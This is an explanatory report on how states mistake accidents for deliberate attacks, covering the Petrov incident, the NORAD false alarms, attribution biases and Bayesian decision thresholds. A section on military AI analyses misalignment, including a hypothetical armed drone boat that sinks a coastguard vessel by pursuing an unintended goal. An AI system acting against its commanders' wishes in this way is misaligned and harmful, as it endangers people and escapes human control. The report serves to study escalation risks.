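# Accidents mistaken for deliberate attacks in nuclear and military crises, and what they imply for military AI

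## What counts as an accident mistaken for an attack

A state mistakes an accident for an attack when it wrongly believes that an alarming event is a hostile act ordered by a rival's leaders. The event can be a fault in a warning computer, a research rocket on a course that looks threatening, a warship exploding at anchor, or a crew shooting down an airliner it mistook for a fighter. Such mistakes are older than nuclear weapons, but nuclear missiles made them far more dangerous. A missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, and whoever must decide how to respond has only a fraction of that time.

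Military AI has renewed interest in the subject. A military AI system is a weapon or decision aid that uses machine learning or similar methods to detect, recommend or act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that others can interpret the errors of military systems as deliberate actions, and that automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond can together cause escalation, even if no AI decides by itself to start a conflict. How a rival would interpret such an error is an open question, and most of the evidence comes from accidents that did not involve AI.

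In this report, an accident is a harmful or alarming event that the leadership of the responsible state neither ordered nor wanted, even if the person who caused it acted on purpose. For example, if a missile crew deliberately shoots down an airliner that it mistook for a bomber, the shootdown counts as an accident.

### Four questions about an alarming event

Anyone who has to interpret such an event, from a duty officer to a head of government, faces four questions:

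1. Did anything happen?
2. What caused it?
3. Did whoever acted know what they were doing?
4. Did the leadership order it?

A false alarm is a warning of an attack when no attack is under way. The United States and Russia detect missile attacks with early-warning satellites, which sense the hot gases of a rocket launch, and early-warning radars, which pick up missiles in flight. Barrett explains in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND Corporation study of how the two countries could stumble into nuclear war, that both look for the same event on both kinds of sensor before they treat it as real. This check screens out alarms that start in only one kind of sensor. It does not catch faults that occur after the sensors, such as the computer chip failure that in 1980 caused a false warning of missiles on their way to the United States, or real objects that look like an attack on both satellite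 and radar.

If something did happen, an observer can still misjudge its cause in two ways. The first is to take harmless activity for a threat. When a state launches a research rocket, for example, the launch is deliberate and only the alarm it causes abroad is unintended. The second is to blame an enemy for a real loss that no enemy caused, such as the sinking of a ship whose own ammunition exploded.

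Often everyone agrees which ship or aircraft fired, and the dispute is about what its crew knew. Misidentification means mistaking a real object for something else, such as an airliner for a military aircraft. In an errant strike, people deliberately use a weapon but hit something they did not mean to hit. The two overlap when, for example, planners wrongly list a building as a depot and a bomb hits that building as aimed.

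Rules of engagement often make it impossible to give a simple yes or no to whether the leadership ordered an act. These rules are orders that tell forces in advance when, where and against whom they may use force. A captain who fires on an approaching aircraft under them has permission to fire at threats but no order to fire at that particular aircraft. Barrett lists unsuitable rules of engagement, poor discipline and operator error among the reasons forces cross a line that their leaders meant to respect. A rival may reasonably hold the leadership responsible for the rules and still be wrong to think that it chose the target.

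A wrong answer to each question produces a different error.

| Question answered wrongly | The error | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything happen? | False alarm | In 1983 Soviet satellites mistook reflected sunlight for an American missile launch |
| What caused it? | Harmless event taken for a threat | In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket resembled a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar |
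| What caused it? | Accidental loss blamed on an enemy | The American battleship *Maine* blew up at Havana in 1898, probably by accident, and many Americans blamed Spain |
| Did whoever acted know what they were doing? | Misidentification read as a knowing act | In 1988 an American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655; by the American account the crew took it for a fighter, and Iran held that they knew |
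| Did the leadership order it? | Errant strike read as ordered | In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade; Washington blamed a targeting error, and Beijing rejected the explanation |

Evidence gets scarcer as the questions move from what happened to what was intended. An observer can use its own instruments to check whether anything happened, and if they wrongly show incoming missiles, the error will be clear within half an hour, provided nobody has fired back. Finding a cause may take wreckage, divers and years of argument. The evidence of what a crew knew is in tapes and memories that the other side controls, and the evidence of what its leaders ordered is in the files they guard most closely. Washington and Tehran agreed that the cruiser had shot down the airliner but disagreed about what the crew knew and what their superiors wanted, which Iran could not have measured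 with any instrument.

The errors also tend to occur together. An observer who decides that a crew knew what it was shooting at will often conclude that somebody told it to shoot. That inference has some basis, since armed forces mostly do what their governments want, but it can be wrong even when the crew did know its target.

### Unauthorised acts, inadvertent escalation, accidental war and pretexts

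An unauthorised act is a deliberate act by a person or unit without the approval of the state's leadership. The leadership may regret it as much as any accident. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without approval from Moscow. The shot was intentional, but an American who concluded that the Kremlin had ordered it would have been wrong. Unauthorised acts are hard to explain away because there is no faulty radar or outdated map to show to the other side, and a government that had given the order would also say that its officer had disobeyed.

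Inadvertent escalation starts with an act that the leadership approved. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND monograph by Morgan and colleagues, treats an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict as escalation only if at least one participant thinks it crosses a significant threshold. Thresholds are therefore subjective, and the two sides may have different ones. In 1995 NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target in Bosnia because the missiles suited the task, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the choice of weapon as a major escalation of the campaign. NATO intended the strike but failed to foresee this interpretation.

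The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Dangerous Thresholds* argues that threats cannot deter inadvertent escalation, because the side that escalates does not realise it is doing so and first needs to learn where its adversary's thresholds are. That knowledge helps less against accidents, since a state that understands its rival perfectly can still bomb the wrong building. The monograph classes such events separately, as accidental escalation. Its leading example is the night of 24 August 1940, when German bombers hit London by mistake and the British responded with their first raid on Berlin.

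Writers use different terms for wars that start this way. Barrett calls a nuclear war "inadvertent" if it begins when one state misreads an exercise, a weather phenomenon or a malfunction as an attack. Other writers would call that an accidental war, meaning one that would not have happened without a technical fault, a false warning or an unauthorised act. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* lists four causes that American policy has tried to prevent: unauthorised use of a weapon, mechanical failure that leads to a detonation, false warning of an attack, and misperception of an international incident. The last two are dangerous only because somebody believes the wrong thing, while the first two do their first damage whatever anyone believes. The victim may then misread what happened when judging whether more is coming.

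The number of accidental wars depends a good deal on the definition. A 2024 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. That may well be right, but authorisation is a strict test. A president who orders a counterattack because a computer has reported missiles that do not exist has authorised a war, but the war is still accidental, because without the false report there would have been no order. A test that counts a war as accidental only if an accident caused it is strict in another way. Nobody knows who fired the first shot at Lexington in 1775, and *Dangerous Thresholds* notes that neither commander had ordered it. The American Revolutionary War began with that shot, but the monograph says the shot did not cause it. An accidental opening does not make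 a war accidental if the war was coming anyway.

A pretext is an incident that leaders use to justify force when they do not believe it was an attack, or do not care whether it was. The clearest cases are staged, such as the fake Polish raid that Nazi agents carried out on a German radio station at Gleiwitz in 1939. The Gulf of Tonkin incident is harder to classify. On 4 August 1964, the crews of American destroyers reported a North Vietnamese attack that had not happened, and the United States bombed North Vietnam in response. *Dangerous Thresholds* suggests it as a further case of accidental escalation, while critics of the Johnson administration have long called it a pretext. Both views could be partly right, because officials who already want to strike have little reason to scrutinize a report that allows them to. Including pretexts in a count of misread accidents would make the count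 too high, but it is difficult for outsiders to establish whether leaders sincerely believed they had been attacked.

### The opposite error

An observer can also mistake a deliberate act for an accident or something harmless, which this report calls a mistaken excuse. On the morning of 7 December 1941, an American radar station in Hawaii picked up the Japanese aircraft heading for Pearl Harbor, but the officer who took the report assumed they were American bombers due from California.

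Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because attacks and accidents can produce the same evidence. In an invented example, a satellite raises an alarm for 80 of 100 real attacks and 30 of 100 harmless events. A radar, whose errors are independent of the satellite's, does so for 90 and 20. A state that reacts when either sensor raises an alarm will miss 2 of 100 attacks and react to 44 of 100 harmless events. A state that waits until both agree will react to only 6 harmless events, but it will miss 28 attacks. No rule for combining the two alarms avoids this trade-off. Better sensors or more time to investigate can reduce both errors together, but a missile attack leaves little time.

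This choice is harshest for nuclear forces. Launch on warning means firing missiles in response to a warning of attack, before the enemy's missiles land and destroy them. Barrett distinguishes it from launch under attack, which also means firing before the enemy's missiles land but requires more evidence, from a larger number of independent sensors. Other things being equal, launch on warning is more vulnerable to false indications of attack. Its defenders accept that risk because they are more afraid of dismissing a real attack, since a state that waits for certainty may have nothing left to fire. Barrett reports that some Russian analysts make this argument.

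A government weighing a rival's apology faces the same trade-off. If it accepts every claim that a strike was a mistake, it invites the rival to attack and apologise, but if it accepts none, it will eventually retaliate for a real mistake.

### Malfunctions and unintended actions of AI systems

The question of whether an actor knew what it was doing is stranger when the actor is partly software. A malfunction occurs when a system fails to work as designed, as when a coding error makes a weapon fire at empty sea. An unintended action occurs when a working system does something its commanders did not want. For example, an armed drone boat instructed to keep a channel clear might sink a coastguard vessel because nobody thought to make an exception. Unintended actions include those of a system pursuing a goal its commanders did not mean to give it, which AI researchers call misalignment.

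The literature does not make this distinction consistently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "malfunction" for both, and splits it into misalignment and "pure malfunction", in which a system stops functioning as intended for some other reason. The US Department of Defense's directive on weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines "failure" broadly as any inability of a system to perform "as intended or designed". Possible causes include coding errors, operator mistakes, jamming, cyberattack and situations that nobody anticipated. The directive also defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. This definition depends only on the result, so it covers both malfunctions and unintended actions.

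The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it leaves out the software that might one day raise a false alarm or recommend a strike. Its wording may already be out of date, because the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (June 2026) announced an order for an updated version. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego gives the deadline as 90 days.

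*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a distinction that fits the question of knowledge more closely. It calls a harmful output a mistake if the AI system did not know that the output would lead to harm its developer did not intend, and it names military applications as a setting where competition could push states to deploy AI despite the risk of severe mistakes. By that definition, an AI mistake resembles a crew's misidentification. A misaligned system that has all the relevant information and acts against its commanders' wishes is closer to an officer who attacks without orders, although there is no officer to hold responsible. The difference could also matter to a rival whose only evidence is radar tracks and wreckage. Shots that go wide or a vessel that steers in circles may suggest a malfunction, but an unintended action by a system in good working order may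 look just like a competent attack.

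## Why observers tend to assume hostile intent

Radar tracks and wreckage often fit both an accident and an attack, so observers fall back on what they already believe about the country responsible. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. This was one of fourteen hypotheses he proposed about how governments misread each other, drawing on diplomatic history and laboratory psychology. He offered no count of cases to support it, only his impression that statesmen had wrongly feared a major hostile act more often than they had been lulled by an aggressor.

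### Rivals seen as more coordinated than they are

Another hypothesis, which bears directly on accidents, is that governments tend to see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Officials know first-hand how much bargaining, muddle and disobedience goes into their own state's actions, but when a rival acts, they see only the result. They then look for a rational plan behind it, even though they know no such plan would explain their own policies. Jervis adds that when another state's action injures or threatens a government, that government tends to believe that was the action's purpose.

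A dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s shows how governments can wrongly assume that a rival's leaders ordered what its agents did. Washington and Berlin were both trying to settle the dispute, but their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so each became more suspicious of the other. Jervis uses the dispute to illustrate a different hypothesis, that a government's actions may give an impression it did not want, for instance because its representatives ignore their instructions.

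Jervis returned to the subject in his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). According to a summary on the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study site for students at a US Air Force graduate school, the book repeats the claim about coordination and adds that actors exaggerate how central they are to other states' policies. A government that does this will find it hard to believe that a stray missile was not meant for it.

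Existing beliefs also affect how people take in new evidence. Jervis cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some with the wrong colour for their suit, such as red spades. People needed a longer look to recognise the altered cards, and at first they sometimes took them for normal ones. Jervis expected beliefs to have more influence when the evidence is ambiguous and when people hold them more confidently. An unexplained explosion during a confrontation with an old enemy meets both conditions.

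Training may have a similar effect. In another experiment that Jervis describes, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. He avoided calling the advanced students less accurate, since people who expect violence also miss less of it. The same could be true of officers who watch warning screens.

### The fundamental attribution error

Psychologists call a related everyday habit the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character or wishes and to give too little weight to their situation. Lumen Learning, a publisher of open textbooks, describes a quiz in which one student wrote five hard questions from his own obscure knowledge and another could answer only one. Students who watched rated the questioner as more intelligent, although the rules had given him the advantage.

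In the usual laboratory test, participants read an essay, learn that the writer had no choice about which side to argue, and then estimate what the writer really thinks. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which repeated well-known psychology experiments on large samples, ran this test on 7,197 people, using a student's essay for or against the death penalty. On a scale from 1 (against the death penalty) to 15 (in favour), participants placed the writer of the favourable essay at 11.0 on average and the writer of the opposing essay at 4.5. If they had fully allowed for the assignment, the two figures would have been about the same. The gap was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The same project failed to reproduce several other famous effects.

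The basic result is solid, but it is unclear how far it extends. In the 2002 study that the project repeated, the gap was 2.5 standard deviations among American students and 0.7 among Japanese students, though both groups were small. Some of the gap may also not be an error. Klein and colleagues found a larger gap among participants who thought the essay more persuasive, and it may be reasonable to suspect that someone who argues a case well believes some of it.

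People tend to explain their own part in negative events by circumstances and other people's by character, according to studies the psychologist Bertram Malle pooled in 2006. Textbooks long taught that this pattern was general, but Malle found the reverse for positive events, and an average difference of about zero once he corrected for journals' tendency to publish studies that find an effect. The result for negative events is the relevant one for military crises, which involve sunk ships and dead pilots. Macmillan's *The Fundamental Attribution Error*, a textbook unit, similarly reports that people make the error more often when a stranger acts badly. It adds that they are more sensitive to circumstances when they have seen someone in different settings, but rival armed forces mostly see each other in one.

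Judging a student essay is very different from judging a missile strike. The essay writer certainly meant to write the essay, and participants had to guess the attitude behind it. After a strike, observers may have to judge whether anyone meant to hit that target at all. Discussion among advisers may not correct their mistakes about intent. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) reports three large experiments on biases, including the tendency to see acts as intentional, in which groups were about as susceptible as individuals.

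### Anger without a belief in intent

People who do not think the harm was deliberate can also press a government to retaliate. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) gave 1,761 Americans, recruited online, a story about a tense dispute between the United States and China over military access to the East China Sea. One group read only the background. Each of the other groups also read about one incident: China shot down an American plane, a Chinese plane making dangerously close passes collided with an American one, the same passes nearly caused a collision, or an American plane crashed in a storm. The American pilot died in every incident except the near miss.

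Unsurprisingly, the shootdown raised support for using force to back American claims, from 40% to 64%. The comparison between the collision and the near miss is more telling, because the Chinese pilot behaved the same way in both and only chance decided whether the planes touched. Support for force was 46% after the near miss and 58% after the collision, even though the two groups had about the same view of China's military intentions before the incident. The death in the storm had no detectable effect on any measure of resolve, so losing a pilot was not enough by itself to increase it.

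Dafoe and colleagues attribute the increase to concern for honour and reputation, and the people who read about a collision did give more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot. The study is a limited guide to crises because its respondents were members of the public reading a short text, and because the Chinese pilot was flying recklessly on purpose, so the collision was hardly a pure accident. But it suggests that people may still want to respond to a death even after they are convinced it was unintended.

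Leaders can add to that pressure by what they say in public. Drawing on two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment in China, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who invoke a foreign provocation, whether real or exaggerated, face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A government that immediately calls an incident an attack will therefore find it harder to accept later that it was an accident.

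### How much an alarm should change a belief

None of this shows that suspicion is a mistake. To judge that, one needs a standard for what a careful observer would conclude from the same evidence, and probability theory provides one. The prior is the probability that the observer gives to an attack before the new evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is an attack than if there is not. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest when probabilities are written as odds:

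posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds of an attack given the evidence. The probability of an attack is those odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose a hypothetical warning system raises an alarm in 90% of attacks and on 0.1% of the occasions when there is no attack. An alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.9/0.001, or 900, which is the system's likelihood ratio. If an observer in calm times puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 10,000, an alarm raises them to 900 to 10,000, a probability of about 8%. If the observer starts from 1 to 100 in a severe crisis, the same alarm raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

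| | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions without an attack | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Occasions with an attack | 1 | 100 |
| False alarms | 10 | 10 |
| True alarms | 0.9 | 90 |
| Chance that a given alarm is real | 8% | 90% |

The system produces the same ten false alarms in both columns, but the number of real attacks, and so of true alarms, differs. An officer who dismisses an alarm in a quiet year and one who believes an identical alarm during a crisis may therefore both be reasoning correctly.

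The observer can use further evidence in the same way, provided its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose a radar that detects 95% of attacks, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no attack, shows nothing. This result is 19 times more likely if there is no attack, so the observer divides the odds of an attack by 19. The probability of an attack falls to about 0.5% in the calm case, but only to 32% in the crisis.

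The likelihood ratio also depends on what a real attack would look like. An alarm showing five missiles is weaker evidence of a surprise nuclear attack than one showing hundreds, because nobody would expect an enemy to start with five. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov took this into account in 1983. The ratio may also fall in a crisis, because more aircraft are flying, crews are tired and both sides may be jamming each other, all of which can cause false alarms. If false alarms became ten times as common, the ratio would drop from 900 to 90, and the crisis alarm would mean a 47% chance of attack instead of 90%. An observer who raises the prior because of a crisis but doesn't adjust the false alarm rate will overestimate the chance of attack.

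### How sure a state must be before it acts

An 8% chance of attack may be far too low to justify one response and more than enough for another. Suppose the probability of attack is p. Acting when there is no attack has a cost, C(false alarm), and failing to act when there is one has a cost, C(missed attack). The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and the expected cost of holding back is p × C(missed attack). Acting is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which means when

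p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(missed attack))

The threshold for nuclear retaliation is normally very high. Firing on a false alarm starts a nuclear war that nobody intended, while waiting during a real attack adds only the losses that firing at once would have prevented. Those losses are smaller than they first appear, because retaliation does not stop missiles already in flight, and a state with submarines hidden at sea can still respond after the first explosions confirm the attack. If such a state judges a mistaken launch to be 99 times as bad as a delayed one, its threshold is 99%, and even the crisis alarm at 90% falls short.

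A warship captain who fears an incoming missile is in the opposite position. Holding fire against a real missile may kill the crew, while firing at a radar echo wastes an interceptor. If the losses are reversed, so that firing wrongly counts as 1 and holding fire wrongly counts as 99, the captain should fire whenever the chance of a real missile is above 1%. That includes the alarm during a calm period, which has an 8% chance of being real.

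Both thresholds depend on how much harm each mistake would do. If the object on the ship's radar might be an airliner carrying as many people as the ship has crew, and the captain values all their lives equally, the threshold rises from 1% to about 50%. The captain of the American cruiser *Vincennes* faced a similar choice in 1988 before shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. A nuclear state's threshold falls if it expects to lose most of its missiles on the ground. If it considers that loss as bad as a mistaken launch, its threshold is 50%, and the crisis alarm is then enough for it to launch. Much of the disagreement about launch on warning is about how much a state would lose by waiting.

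The formula leaves out a third choice, waiting and looking again, which is valuable when better evidence will arrive while there is still time to act. The formula also doesn't account for the rival's reaction. Putting bombers on alert is a small, reversible step, so a government might do it even when it thinks an attack is unlikely. But the rival will see the bombers and may raise its own estimate of the chance of attack.

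### Telling a bias from a reasonable inference

The threshold changes how one should read Jervis's impression that false fears outnumber missed threats. A captain who judges probabilities perfectly and fires whenever the chance of attack is 8% will be mistaken in about 92 of every 100 such decisions. Someone who counted those mistakes would conclude that the captain was paranoid, though the captain never believed an attack was likely. Jervis himself noted that decision-makers would not necessarily serve their own values by correcting for a tendency to suspect others, since they may fear the consequences of trusting an enemy more than those of needless tension.

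An observer who misjudges another country's intentions is not necessarily biased. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler, but he fitted each ambiguous Nazi action into what he already believed, and in Jervis's account his method hardly differed from that of Neville Chamberlain, who was wrong. After 1871 the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck mainly wanted to keep the peace, but his manoeuvres looked much like those he had used to prepare for war, and for at least ten years most European statesmen suspected him of aggressive plans. They were mistaken, but a country's record is legitimate evidence of its intentions, and Bismarck's record gave them reason to be suspicious.

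Bias is easier to identify in how people handle evidence. One sign is that they treat evidence as confirming their view when it fits the alternative equally well. In 1940 Britain and Norway detected German ships heading towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break out into the Atlantic and took the ships' course as proof, though an invasion fleet would have begun on the same course. Because the course fit both explanations about equally well, the sighting should have barely changed their beliefs about where the ships were going. In that case the error hid an attack, but it can also lead observers to expect one that isn't coming. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 100 that a rival is preparing for war. Ten incidents follow, each equally likely whether or not the rival is preparing. If the observer wrongly doubles the odds after each incident, they end at about 10 to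 1 when they should still be 1 to 100.

Belief in a coordinated enemy can also lead observers to mistake an accident for an attack, though more subtly. A single strike on a worthless target, with no follow-up, is an odd way to begin a war, and that should count as evidence against a deliberate attack. But an observer who assumes that everything a rival does has a purpose will invent one, perhaps a test of resolve or a warning, and then discount that evidence. Rivals do sometimes act for such reasons, so the observer can test the explanation by asking whether they would have predicted this particular strike from the supposed purpose beforehand, and whether they would accept the same reasoning about an accident by their own forces.

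Historians can apply these tests to individual decisions, but judging how much bias matters overall is much harder. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, concluded that wars and misperceptions both vary too much for anyone to say definitively how one affects the other. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon, interviewed for Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* (2007), did not regard biases as the main explanation for decisions to go to war.

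Jervis recommended that officials write down in advance what evidence would count against their view of a rival, and that governments appoint people to argue for the unpopular interpretation, preferably people who believe it. Simply telling officials that they tend to assume hostile intent may not help. Renshon mentioned an experiment in which making people more aware of the fundamental attribution error made them commit it more.

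## False missile warnings: the Petrov incident and the NORAD alarms

Officers who watch for nuclear missiles have only minutes to weigh an alarm against what they already believe about the enemy. In the best-known case, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, judged on 26 September 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Many writers credit him with preventing a nuclear war. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are less famous but much better documented, because the United States has declassified many of the papers about them.

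### The Oko satellites

In 1983 the Soviet Union had a ring of ground radars that could detect warheads once they rose above the horizon, which gave its leaders perhaps 15 minutes of warning. It had just connected a group of satellites called Oko ("eye") to its command system to extend the warning to about 30 minutes. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) used the satellites' orbits, the physics of missile exhaust and public information to work out how the satellites operated.

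Nine satellites took turns watching the American missile fields. Each followed an elongated orbit that took it about 32,000 km above northern Europe, where it looked across the edge of the earth at the United States. From this shallow angle, a rising missile soon appeared against black space. Sunlight reflected from clouds or the ground had to pass through a lot of air to reach the satellite. The sensors probably used infrared wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, so the air blocked most of this light. Missile exhaust consists mainly of the same two gases, but it shines brightly at those wavelengths because it is hot. However, the satellite could not see a missile until it had climbed out of the lower atmosphere, at 10 to 40 km depending on the wavelength.

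### The night of 26 September 1983

Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' control centre south of Moscow. His job was to check any warning and tell the warning system's headquarters whether he thought it was real. Headquarters reported to the General Staff, which would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, about retaliation. Relations with Washington were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner.

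Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and the word "launch" lit up on a red screen. The system registered one missile from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. According to a case study by Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, Petrov checked other Oko satellites, whose readings matched, but bad weather prevented visual confirmation. Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) describes him spending five minutes with a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He then judged the alarm false.

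Petrov explained his reasons in interviews years later. He expected an American first strike to be massive, so five missiles from a single base made no sense. Soviet radars had detected nothing. The satellite system was new, its makers had rushed it into service, and he had spent weeks debugging its main computer. Even the alert's high reliability rating bothered him, because he didn't think the system could technically give one in those conditions. He also had a gut feeling that the alarm was false, but he put the odds at only 50-50. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) reports that Petrov could not relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed.

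The lack of radar confirmation was at first only weak evidence of a false alarm. The radars could detect a missile only during roughly the last 15 minutes of a half-hour flight, so five minutes after a launch they would have shown nothing even in a real attack. The lack of detections became strong evidence only later, when warheads should have been above the horizon.

### Sunlight on clouds

Sunlight reflected off clouds probably caused the alarm. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch, to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have continued straight to the sun at the moment of the alarm. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, and the satellite's shallow viewing angle normally suppressed reflections. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds over the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted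 as mirrors, and the shallow angle then produced an exceptionally strong reflection. High clouds would have made the glare worse because there was less air above them to absorb the light. As different clouds caught the sun, the number of apparent launches rose from one to five.

Forden and colleagues present this as an informed guess, since they did not establish that there were high clouds over Malmstrom that day. But the following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite above the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, which would make sense if glare had been the problem. The glare explanation is harder to reconcile with Chatham House's statement that other Oko satellites gave matching readings, because the glare depended on one satellite's position.

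### Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) gives the popular account that only Petrov's doubts stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) makes a slightly weaker claim, that he "almost certainly averted a nuclear disaster". Both assume that a report of an attack would have led to a launch.

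Several people would have had to act on Petrov's report before a launch. It would have gone next to warning headquarters and the General Staff. Chatham House describes a possible preliminary command that would have prepared the system to carry a launch order, but someone at the top would still have had to give that order. Chatham House also reports a belief that the Soviet posture was launch under attack, which requires more evidence than launch on warning. Russian experts have said that this doctrine requires the detection of a massive attack, and five missiles fell far short of that. Some Western analysts, however, believe that Russia would launch in response to less. In any case, radars would have shown nothing when the warheads should have come into view, and there would still have been some time to notice.

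Petrov may not have controlled whether his superiors heard about the alarm. He recalled that the General Staff was calling him for information, so Forden and colleagues think the system may have forwarded the warnings automatically. If it did, the generals had already received them and needed his advice on whether to believe them.

Petrov's advice could still have mattered a great deal. Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, and Chatham House estimates that they had only eight to 15 minutes for checks. Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack, and that any of his fellow officers would have reported one. The second claim is untestable, but if it is true, the same alarm with another officer on duty would have reached Moscow as a confirmed attack. That is worrying even if a launch would probably not have followed.

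Nearly everything known about Petrov's reasoning comes from Petrov himself. The Soviet authorities kept the incident secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s, when a retired general, Yuri Votintsev, mentioned it in his memoirs. Votintsev's account is a second source for the alarm, but we have only Petrov's word for the 50-50 estimate, the claim about his colleagues, and his belief that investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat for faulty equipment. They eventually reprimanded him for errors in the logbook. Retellings also disagree about what he did. Sweeney writes that he decided not to notify his superiors, while Chatham House reports that he told them the alarm was false.

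If he did tell them that, he left out how unsure he was. A 50% chance of attack would not have justified launching when the state could still retaliate later, but it might have frightened the General Staff into raising the alert level. Petrov stopped a false warning early and may well have spared his superiors a dangerous quarter of an hour, but the evidence does not show that they would otherwise have started a war.

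### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian organisation, collected satellite and radar data at its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It sent warnings to other command posts, including those at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. On 9 November 1979, screens at all three command posts showed a massive Soviet attack.

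The alarm came from a simulated attack that somehow moved into the live warning display while NORAD was testing software on its computers. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, calls that a distortion. NORAD's commander wrote months later that he was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests and been refused for lack of funds.

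The fullest official account is a secret report to President Jimmy Carter from his defense secretary, Harold Brown, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo. The NORAD screens showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines alone, and a later collection from the National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed something was wrong, because they also received some data directly from the sensors. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found no submarine-launched missiles. In less than six minutes the officers concluded that the attack was not real, and never convened the emergency conference that would have included the president.

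By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his report was secret and no more than 12 days old when Odom forwarded it, so it is probably the better evidence of what commanders ordered. Missile crews may still have reacted to the warning on their own. Forden and colleagues describe them strapping into their chairs and preparing to launch.

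Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, William Odom, the White House military aide who had forwarded Brown's report, interpreted the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. In its reply, the United States called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, found the reply needlessly insulting and thought the United States could hardly blame the Soviets for worrying. Brezhnev may have wanted to embarrass Washington and also been worried about the errors, but Odom treated the first motive as if it ruled out the second.

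### A failed chip, June 1980

The next major alarm came at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more 18 seconds later. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any missiles. The SAC duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because any bombers on the ground when missiles arrived would be lost.

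The display cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut down their engines but stay in the aircraft. Then SAC's screens showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched missiles. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a declassified NORAD chronology, records sudden counts, such as 200 and 2,000, that differed between command posts. The command posts all concluded within minutes that the data were false, but the incident took about half an hour to end.

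The Pentagon's duty officer convened a higher-level conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The checklist for that conference included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of missile counts. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD could not see the error because it had no display of what it was sending.

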